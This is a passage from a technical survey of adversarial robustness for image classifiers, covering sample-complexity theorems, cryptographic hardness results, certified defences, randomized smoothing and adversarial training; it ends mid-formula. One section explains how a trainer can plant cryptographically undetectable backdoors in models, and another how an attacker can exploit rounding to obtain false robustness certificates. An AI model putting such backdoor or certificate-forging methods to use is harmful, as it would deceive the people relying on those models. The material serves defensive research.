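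The construction uses m inputs, all with the correct label +1, spaced so far apart that the attacker cannot turn two of them into the same point. The class has a rule for every subset of these inputs. That rule labels everything +1 except for a few hidden points, which lie within the attacker's reach of exactly the inputs in that subset. No two rules share a hidden point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1, because giving two points all four combinations of labels would require two rules with a hidden point in common.

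A learner choosing from a class of rules can reject every rule that is vulnerable at an input it has seen. But if every rule in the class is vulnerable at a fixed share of the inputs, the rule it picks must then be vulnerable at inputs it has not seen. Montasser and colleagues proved that for every sample size there is such a class, for which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They combined these classes into a single one on which the learner fails at every sample size.

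The learner can avoid this problem if it may output a rule from outside the class, which is called improper learning. In the construction above, it can take a majority vote of any three rules. At most one of the three is wrong at any point, so the vote is +1 everywhere and has no weak points. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper method works for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed changes, but the number of examples they needed could be exponential in v.

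Two papers have since removed the need for these extra examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) that about v/β examples are enough when some rule in the class is perfectly robust, and about v/β² when none is and the learner has to come within β of the best. Both results match the number of examples ordinary learning needs, up to constant factors. Montasser independently proved the v/β result slightly earlier in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026).

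Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains many robust rules, each on a random selection that keeps every example with probability one half, and combines them by vote. Suppose that after removing one training example, the vote of the remaining rules fails on some altered version of it. Any rule that gets this altered version wrong must have been trained without the example, because robust training protects all the examples it uses. If this happened for q examples, at least a sixteenth of the rules would each fail on q/5 or more of them, and so must have been trained without any of those. A random selection leaves out a given set of q/5 examples with probability only 2^(−q/5). The VC dimension limits how many different patterns of failure are possible, so for large q these small probabilities cannot add up to a sixteenth. Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain q ≤ 60v.

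This does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues' result. Linear classifiers with 3,072 weights have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so the general bound is thousands of examples with or without an attacker. The bell-curve task is much easier than the worst case. It takes one example for clean accuracy and a number proportional to √d for robust accuracy, both well below the general bound.

The theorem also gives little direct guidance for CIFAR-10. A network's VC dimension is usually at least about as large as its number of parameters, which is often in the millions, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. More importantly, the guarantee is relative to the best rule in the class, so it doesn't help if the architecture contains no robust rule. It also assumes that robust training finds the rule with the fewest errors under attack, which adversarial training only approximates.

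The number of training examples needed also depends on how an error is defined. All the results above assume that the correct label stays the same when the attacker changes the input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) instead requires the classifier to give the correct label for the altered input, and shows that the number of examples needed can then grow exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. Its example is a rule that is true when every bit in some fixed set is 1. If the set has 20 bits, only about one random input in a million makes the rule true, so an ordinary sample will hardly ever show which bits matter. But a random input has about 10 of those bits set to 1, so an attacker who flips the other 10 can make the rule true, producing a kind of input the learner has never seen.

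### When the attacker has only k possible changes

Suppose a designer only wants to remove a fixed list of changes, such as rotations by whole degrees or a few published patterns. The attacker then has at most k options for each input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, treat this as a game between the attacker and a learner that has clean training data and access to the possible changes. To come within β of the best robust error in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most about

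$$n \approx \frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big(k\,v\,\log^{3/2+\alpha}(kv)+\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

examples, where α can be any positive number. Apart from the logarithm, this grows in proportion to k, so a list twice as long needs about twice as many examples.

If some rule in the class withstands the whole list, a simpler count gives a much slower growth. With k versions each, n training examples make nk points, and a class of VC dimension v can label these in at most (enk/v)^v ways. A rule with a robust error above β survives all the changes to n random examples with probability at most (1−β)ⁿ, or about e^(−βn). Leaving out a technical step, the chance that any bad rule survives becomes small at roughly

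$$n \approx \frac{v}{\beta}\,\log\frac{k}{\beta}$$

Montasser gives essentially this figure, v log(k)/β, for a single run of robust training, and also shows why the VC-dimension-1 construction does not apply when the attacker has only a short list of possible changes. That construction needs 2^(m−1) hidden points within reach of each input, so an attacker with k possible changes can use it on only about log₂ k inputs.

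The logarithm of k has a concrete meaning, since log₂ k is the number of bits it takes to specify one change from the list. In this bound, adversarial examples that are short to describe therefore take less data to remove. The difference between rotations and ordinary small perturbations is very large:

| Changes the attacker may make to a CIFAR-10 image | k | Bits to specify one |
|---|---:|---:|
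| Add one fixed pattern, or nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Rotate by a whole number of degrees, up to 30 either way | 61 | 6 |
| The same rotations, with a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction | 2,989 | 12 |
| Move every number by up to 8 steps out of 255 | 17³⁰⁷² | 12,557 |

Montasser's 2026 result removes k from the sample size, leaving v/β, but the learner has to run robust training many times and combine the resulting models by vote. The number of runs is proportional to a second measure of the class, the dual VC dimension. This dimension equals v for linear classifiers, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, or 2,047 when v is 10. Montasser also proved that a learner using fewer runs can fail however much data it has, whereas three runs are enough in ordinary learning.

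This theorem comes closer than any other to showing that sufficiently simple adversarial examples can be removed. It covers changes that are known in advance, bounds the amount of data needed to handle them, and holds for new inputs as well as the training examples. However, it still leaves a share β of inputs vulnerable, does not cover changes that are not on the list, and guarantees a robust rule only if the class contains one.

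Working through the list of changes also takes time and memory. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) builds a robust learner out of an ordinary one. The number of calls to the ordinary learner has to grow with log k, where k is the number of changes on the list, but the method stores every altered example, so its memory and running time grow with k itself. That is manageable for 2,989 changes but impossible for 17³⁰⁷², unless the harmful changes can be sampled without listing them.

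A designer who has no list of the possible perturbations can use successful attacks instead. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) bounds how many such attacks a learner needs to see. The bound depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner that is corrected after each one. This dimension can be infinite even for very simple classes, such as rules that compare a single real number with a threshold, and the bound then gives no finite limit.

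Resisting most changes instead of all of them can also require less data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a class where resisting every change takes a number of examples proportional to log(1/ρ), while resisting all but a share ρ of changes takes a constant number, as in ordinary learning. Resisting most changes is a much weaker aim, because adversarial examples are often a tiny share of the possible changes and attackers search for them.

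### Robust classifiers that no efficient algorithm can find

All these sample sizes assume unlimited computing power. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a task that needs this assumption. Each input is one bit followed by a long string. In class 0, the first bit is 0 and the string comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. In class 1, the first bit is 1 and the string is truly random.

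A classifier can label every unaltered input correctly by reading its first bit, but the attacker can set that bit to 0. A robust classifier therefore has to tell the generator's strings from random ones, which no efficient algorithm can do without a secret number called the trapdoor. A classifier with the trapdoor built in is robust and fast, but training cannot find it in any reasonable time.

This attack changes one bit, needs no search, and is the same for every input, and the designer may know it beforehand. In the terms of the previous theorems, k is 2, and a moderate number of examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time. So even for adversarial examples this simple, there can be no general guarantee that an efficient training method will remove them.

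In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out that the trapdoor classifier is efficient only if the attacker flips a fixed, small number of bits, because the classifier has to try every possible set of flips. They add an error-correcting code, which lets the classifier correct the flipped bits first, and obtain a task where an efficient classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits but is still infeasible to learn. In another task, the learner can generate fresh labelled examples and still cannot find a robust classifier. They also construct tasks where robust classifiers exist but none of them is efficient.

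These results depend on unproven assumptions. The task of Bubeck, Lee and colleagues requires factoring large numbers to be hard, which would not be true for a large quantum computer. Degwekar and colleagues' error-correcting version requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Their task with fresh examples depends on noisy linear equations being hard to solve (learning parity with noise and learning with errors). The tasks with no efficient robust classifier need functions that are hard to compute on average, but no cryptography.

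None of these results needs the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the refutation of this hypothesis in October 2026. The cryptographic assumptions allow algorithms faster than exponential time, as long as they are slower than polynomial time, and factoring has had such algorithms for decades. A proof that P = NP would overturn all the results about learning, but that question is open.

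It is doubtful that classifying photographs resembles these tasks. Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, by their definition, can be used to build one-way functions. They would be very surprised if natural image classification could be used to build cryptography, and suggest, optimistically, that an efficient method exists for natural tasks but nobody has discovered it yet. However, their definition of hardness requires one efficient attacker to defeat every efficiently learned classifier, so a task that is hard in a weaker sense might yield no cryptography.

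*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) avoids cryptographic assumptions by considering only algorithms that query averages over the data, never individual examples. It gives a task that these algorithms can learn easily in the ordinary sense but need exponentially many queries to learn robustly.

### Where gradient descent ends up

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that two-layer networks with random weights and almost any number of hidden units have adversarial examples before any training. With the usual scaling, an input with d dimensions has length √d, while the network's score and the length of its gradient are both around 1. A step of constant length against the gradient can then change the sign of the score, provided the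 gradient stays roughly the same along the step, and most of the proof shows that it does. For d = 3,072, the input has a length of about 55 and the step is a few units long.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training sometimes produces a non-robust network even when a robust network of the same kind fits the data. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended this result to clustered data, where the trained network is accurate on new inputs but still not robust.

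A linear classifier shows where the weakness comes from. Suppose there are m clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. A linear rule that scores +1 or −1 at every centre needs a weight vector of length √(m/d), so its decision boundary is only √(d/m) from each centre, or about 5.5 for d = 3,072 and 100 clusters. A two-layer network could instead use a separate hidden unit for each cluster, switched on only near its centre. An attacker would then have to move an input by a fixed fraction of the centres' length, which is about 55. Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient descent is biased towards networks about as fragile as the linear rule. An attacker can use one direction, a combination of all the cluster centres, against nearly every input.

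Both results on trained networks apply to two-layer networks trained on unaltered examples by an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They explain why ordinary training can miss a robust solution that the architecture allows, but they do not show that adversarial training misses it too.

### Weaknesses that someone has planted

A model's trainer may also create adversarial examples on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this with digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. The trainer alters the model so that it checks whether small details of the input contain a valid signature for the rest of it, and changes its answer if they do. The trainer can then use a secret key to slightly alter any input and get the answer they want. Anyone without the key would have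 to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

Someone who can read the model's code would notice the signature check. For certain networks with random first-layer weights, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore hide the backdoor in the choice of those weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data. They can produce a classifier that is indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example. So an efficient procedure that never certifies a vulnerable model of this kind must almost always reject the honest model too.

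*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose, for example, that inputs are strings of bits and the correct label is the parity of some of those bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd. To label a string x, the user picks a random string r, flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1, and has the model label both the result and r. The two correct labels differ exactly when the parity of x is odd. Each query by itself is completely random, so the attacker's chosen x never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating this with new random strings makes an error very unlikely.

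The method depends on the structure of the correct labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of it work for labels close to linear functions, polynomials, or functions dominated by a few parity-like patterns. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have this kind of structure.

### Detecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, computing time aside, building a model that refuses to answer when it detects an attack is not much easier than building one that answers correctly despite the attack. If a model never raises an alarm on unaltered inputs, and either answers correctly or raises an alarm for every change of up to ε, it can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without any alarms.

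Given an altered input, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for a point that raises no alarm, and returns the model's label for that point. The search always succeeds, because the original input is within ε/2 and raises no alarm. The point it finds is at most ε from the original, so the label must be correct. The search may be far too slow to be practical, but it needs no additional training data.

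The reduction also works in the other direction, turning a classifier that withstands perturbations up to ε/2 into a detector that works up to ε. Tramèr used the detector-to-classifier direction to check published detectors. Most of their reported results, if correct, would have implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had trained.

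## Proofs that a particular network has no adversarial example nearby

The theorems so far apply to every classifier, or to every way of training one. A designer with a finished network can ask more narrowly whether any perturbation of a particular image, within the budget, changes the network's classification. A proof that none does is called a certificate. Certificates are the only evidence for the strongest grade of removal, and better attacks cannot overturn them.

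How robust a classifier is and how easily its robustness can be proved are separate questions. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that certificates for a linear classifier are easy to compute, because a short formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary, but that this distance may be tiny. A deep network may be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. Most certified methods therefore change the training or the architecture to make proofs possible.

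### Pushing a box of inputs through the layers

An ℓ∞ budget lets each input number vary over an interval, so the allowed inputs form a box around the image. Interval bound propagation starts from this box and works through the network one layer at a time, using the ranges from the previous layer to compute the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the network classifies every input in the box correctly.

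For a layer with weight matrix W, the midpoints of the ranges pass through as an ordinary input would, and their half-widths are multiplied by |W|, which is W with all its entries made positive. For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, the half-width of the score at 8/255 is 0.96, exactly the amount by which the best attack changes the score. With more layers, the bounds become too wide because the calculation ignores that different units depend on the same inputs.

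Suppose a network has inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.1. Its hidden units are u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, set to zero if negative, and the correct label leads by u − v − 0.45. Here u lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and v between 0 and 0.4, so these intervals give a lower bound on the lead of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, which is too low to prove robustness. But u can't be 0.8 while v is 0.4, because u is 0.8 only when both inputs are at their lowest, and v is then 0.2. The lead equals 2x₂ − 0.45, which never falls below 0.15, so the network is robust here.

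The proof works if we split the box at x₁ = 0.6. If x₁ is at most 0.6, then v is at most 0.3 and the lead is at least 0.05. If x₁ is at least 0.6, then u is at least 0.9 and the lead is again at least 0.05.

A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases, usually by whether a hidden unit is on or off, until it proves the box safe or finds an adversarial example. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, so the search can take a very long time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed a leading verifier 1,000 seconds per image. Checking the best CIFAR-10 networks from one training method against perturbations of up to 2/255 took 1,585 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and hardly changed the results.

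### Training a network to be verifiable

Verifiers usually fail on networks that were not trained to be verified. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 2/255. They could not verify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

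Certified training computes the loss as if the correct label had the lowest score the interval bounds allow and every other label had the highest, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. Adversarial training instead minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, the loss on the examples its attack finds. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than intervals tends to produce worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

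Training on intervals alone greatly lowers clean accuracy, so recent methods also train on adversarial examples. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains a second network to reproduce a first network's predictions even when under attack, while an interval loss keeps the second network verifiable. At 2/255, the second network has 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between the last two figures, which are about three points apart, but its clean accuracy is nine points below the first network's.

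At 8/255 the same method has only 53.69% clean accuracy and 35.84% certified accuracy. Plain interval training, which is several years older, certifies 35.28%. Kaulen and colleagues retuned four methods and concluded that progress at this budget has stalled. They also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings using separate images, the results were always worse, so many published figures are probably somewhat too high.

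### Layers that cannot amplify a change

An alternative is to choose an architecture whose output cannot change much faster than its input. Suppose the network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most L in ℓ2 distance. A perturbation of length r then moves the list of scores by at most Lr. At worst, this movement lowers the top score and raises the runner-up equally, by Lr/√2 each, and the top label's lead shrinks by √2·Lr. The answer therefore cannot change within a distance of

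$$R = \frac{\text{top score} - \text{second score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Running the network once gives both scores, so the certificate is almost free once L is known.

For an ordinary network, multiplying the most that each layer can stretch its input gives a valid L, but L is usually so large that R is too small to be useful. A large lead alone does not protect against adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues plot one CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappears within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

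Lipschitz networks use only layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing lengths. Some designs add a penalty to the training loss, which keeps the matrix only roughly orthogonal. Others compute the matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, such as the matrix exponential of A − Aᵀ. Training also has to reward a large lead for the correct class's score over the runner-up's, because otherwise the certified distances are valid but close to zero.

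Attention, the central operation of transformers, does not fit this scheme. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) also dropped convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one place, and its training steps move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. This takes little enough computation to be practical for networks of up to two billion parameters.

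On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This agrees with the direction of Bubeck and Sellke's law but does not test the formula. On CIFAR-10, a network with four times the parameters certified more images at a distance of 0.14, but at 0.42 certified accuracy fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to the small training set. When they added artificially generated images, larger networks did improve.

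### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier and does not require access to its internals. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, classifies the result, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how large a perturbation can be without changing that label.

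Suppose the original classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of an image. A perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The proof uses nothing about the classifier except p, so it has to assume the worst possible arrangement of the region labelled A. Of all the regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with the cloud moving towards it. Since Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, this boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. The perturbation brings the image r closer to it, so the share of copies still labelled A is at least

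$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is more than half, and A still wins, as long as r is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The radius is the noise level multiplied by Φ⁻¹(p), which converts the vote into a number of standard deviations. An even split gives a radius of zero. With noise of 0.5 and a vote of at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64 in ℓ2 distance.

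Brau and colleagues note that smoothed classifiers are closely related to Lipschitz networks, because Φ⁻¹(p) cannot change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original classifier does.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes a clear vote harder to get. Noise of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues instead removed most of the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to undo added noise, and passed the result to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The proof treats the two models as one classifier, so the formula still holds. Some other defences also clean images with a diffusion model but have no proof. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*,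 found that the cleaned images differ more from the originals as the noise grows. They raised certified accuracy by training the classifier on noise chosen to cause the most harmful errors.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate uses a statistical lower bound on it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings, with 100 noisy copies to pick the label, another 10,000 to estimate p, and an error probability of 0.001. If the lower bound is under one half, the classifier gives no answer. Even when all 10,000 copies get the chosen label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, which limits R to about 3.2σ.

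### Smoothing and per-pixel budgets

A perturbation that changes each of d numbers by up to ε has an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For R = 0.64, that is about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 0.4/255 for an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528. If the photograph is stored in whole brightness steps of 1/255, no pixel can change by as little as 0.4/255, so the per-pixel guarantee covers only the photograph itself.

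Certifying the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 this way requires R = 1.74. With noise of σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, R can be at most 3.2σ = 1.6, which is too small. With σ = 1, the network would have to give the same label to about 96% of the copies, with noise as large as the whole brightness range.

Changing the shape of the noise does not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of distributions with independent noise on each pixel, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d or faster, which scales no better than bell-curve noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible classifier must have a standard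 deviation of order ε√d on 99% of pixels, apart from a factor that depends on how clear the vote is. For ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, ε√d is about six times the range from black to white.

These limits apply to a method of proof and don't imply that the networks have adversarial examples. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states the key assumption that the certificate uses only the share p. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes how using more information about the original classifier gives larger radii, although one earlier algorithm of this kind was about 100 times slower. The limits also matter less for small images and small budgets. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the required R is 0.43, and noise of 0.5 with a vote of 81% is enough. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that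 some of the best certified ℓ∞ results come from converted ℓ2 guarantees.

### How much the best networks certify

The table gives leading results from 2025 and 2026. It also includes SortNet, an older Lipschitz architecture that still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison. The LipNeXt figures are records among Lipschitz networks.

| Method | Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Work per certificate |
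|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | Verifier search |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Verifier search |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | One run |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | One run |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | One run |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | One run |
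| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | One run |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, σ = 1 | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0 | 69.6% | 62.0% | Thousands of runs |

The smoothing figures come from Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), who tested Carlini and colleagues' method on 250 photographs in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. A certificate at distance 0 shows only that the correct label's lead in the vote is statistically significant, so this row is not comparable with LipNeXt's result at distance 1. Adding noise of 2 lowers clean accuracy from 88.6% for the underlying classifier to 46.8% for the method.

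The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 can be compared, because every perturbation that changes each number in an image by less than 1.95/255 has an ℓ2 length below 0.42. LipNeXt's certificates therefore cover 55.8% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of almost 2/255. AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at 2/255, but LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 13 points higher. The comparison isn't entirely fair to AD-CERT, a small seven-layer network, because this version of LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and was also trained on generated images.

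The ImageNet guarantees are weak by the standards of per-pixel attacks. Raising every pixel value in a photograph by one brightness step is a change of length 1.52, which exceeds the larger of LipNeXt's two budgets.

Certified networks are also less accurate under attack than adversarially trained ones, which now keep about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though that figure is not proven. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) observes that certified defences often either take much longer to run or do worse under actual attacks. Better verifiers would not close this gap for AD-CERT, because the network itself is less robust. At 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%, less than one percentage point above its proven accuracy.

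### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a network's answer is stable, even if the answer is wrong. If a network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, a certificate for that photograph guarantees that the network will still classify it as a dog after any small change. Certified accuracy excludes such errors by checking the test labels, but a user with a new photograph has no label to check.

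The guarantee also covers only some inputs. Even SortNet leaves about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images either misclassified or without a certificate at 8/255, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of these. Nor does the guarantee cover changes outside the stated distance, such as slight rotations. The universal patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built for ImageNet can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 15, far more than a certificate at a distance of 1 covers.

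With smoothing, each certificate also has a small probability of being wrong, typically up to one in a thousand. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses. They add that most evaluations have used 1,000 test images or fewer because each image requires thousands of runs. The error probability is the easier problem to fix. If every copy votes the same way, doubling the number of copies reduces the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius.

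Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. They also warn that a common method of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

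*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that even a formally verified certifier that computed exactly issued false certificates, because the network it certified rounded its numbers. An attacker who controls the weights can exploit this rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. Murray's remedy is to calculate how much rounding could change the scores for any input within the budget, and to allow for that before issuing a certificate.

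## Benchmark trials of adversarial training and of changed architectures

Adversarially trained networks have no proofs of robustness, but they withstand actual attacks much better than certified networks do. Many groups have trained networks adversarially and tested them with the same standard attacks, so their results show roughly how much each change to the training or the architecture has helped.

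### Adversarial training step by step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the weight update. In each training step, the program takes a batch of images, typically one or two thousand, and runs PGD on each image against the current weights. It then computes the loss on the altered images and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The next step needs new perturbations because changing the weights changes which perturbations fool the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on ten fixed patterns without adding new ones during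 training, and an eleventh pattern still fooled it.

All these attacks take a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure it in forward passes, where one forward pass is the compute needed to get the network's scores for an image. An ordinary training step takes about three per image, one to compute the scores and two to work out how each weight should change. A PGD step takes only two, because it needs the gradient for the image and not for the weights, so the usual ten steps take 20. With the loss function they use, the rest of the training step takes seven, which brings the total to 27, nine times as much as an ordinary step.

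That loss function is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It treats giving the right answer and giving a stable answer as separate aims:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and KL measures how much two such lists differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises the network if an attacker can change its probabilities, whether or not they were originally right. A larger β puts more weight on stability and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

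RobustBench lists two networks of the same design that show the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training gives 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, while TRADES gives 84.92% and 53.08%. But TRADES may not account for all of the gain in robust accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes robust overfitting, in which an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter stopped PGD training near the peak and got 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy without TRADES, although their network was twice as wide.

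A loss of clean accuracy can also bring only a very small gain in robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network with several values of β on 50 million artificial images. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.09 points. Raising it further, to 6, lowered both.

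### Why training against one-step attacks can fail

A one-step attack would need about five forward passes instead of 27. But when Wong and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack that always started from the unaltered image, its accuracy under PGD was zero. The network had learned to withstand one-step examples without becoming robust, which can happen in at least two ways.

In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio found a problem with adversarial training that they called label leaking. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a simple formula to compute a perturbation from the image, the weights and the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about the label. A network trained on such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them. A sign of this is higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones, even though the attack is meant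 to cause errors. Computing the perturbation from the network's own prediction instead of the correct label removes the leak.

The other way is overshooting. Suppose that the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, after the attacker has gone a fraction t of the way along the FGSM step, is

$$1-8t(1-t)$$

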